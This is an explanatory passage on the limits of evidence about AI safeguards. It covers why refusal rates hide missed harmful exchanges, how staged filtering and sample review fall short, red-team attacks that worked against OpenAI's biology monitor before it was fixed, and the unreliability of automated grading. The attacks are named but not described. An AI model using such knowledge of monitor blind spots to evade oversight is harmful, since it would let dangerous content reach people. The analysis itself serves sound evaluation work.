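Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of these figures about their own products. They can count how many exchanges a safeguard refuses, but not how many harmful ones it lets through. For example, a safeguard that refuses 500 of a million exchanges has a refusal rate of 0.05%, whether it caught 90 of 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly refused 410 harmless ones, or caught 400 of 4,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly refused 100 harmless ones.

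Staged checking makes the filter's misses harder to find, because the stronger model never reads what the filter passes. A developer could have experts review a random sample of the passed exchanges, but the sample would have to be very large. If one passed exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain no harmful exchanges about nine times out of ten.

Tests by paid attackers give some indication of what gets past safeguards. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across OpenAI's biology test questions, and OpenAI fixed them. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the text of its policy, which most attackers could not. Such tests find only the attacks that the testers think of, and the results depend on the testers' skill and the time they spend.

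The scoring adds further uncertainty. Anthropic used language models both to write checklists and to grade the detail of the attackers' answers against them. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues found that automatic evaluators often accept wrong answers to harmful requests, so some of the counted attacks may have produced nothing usable. An attack that drew out one correct and important step could also fall below the threshold for being counted, which was half an unprotected model's score.
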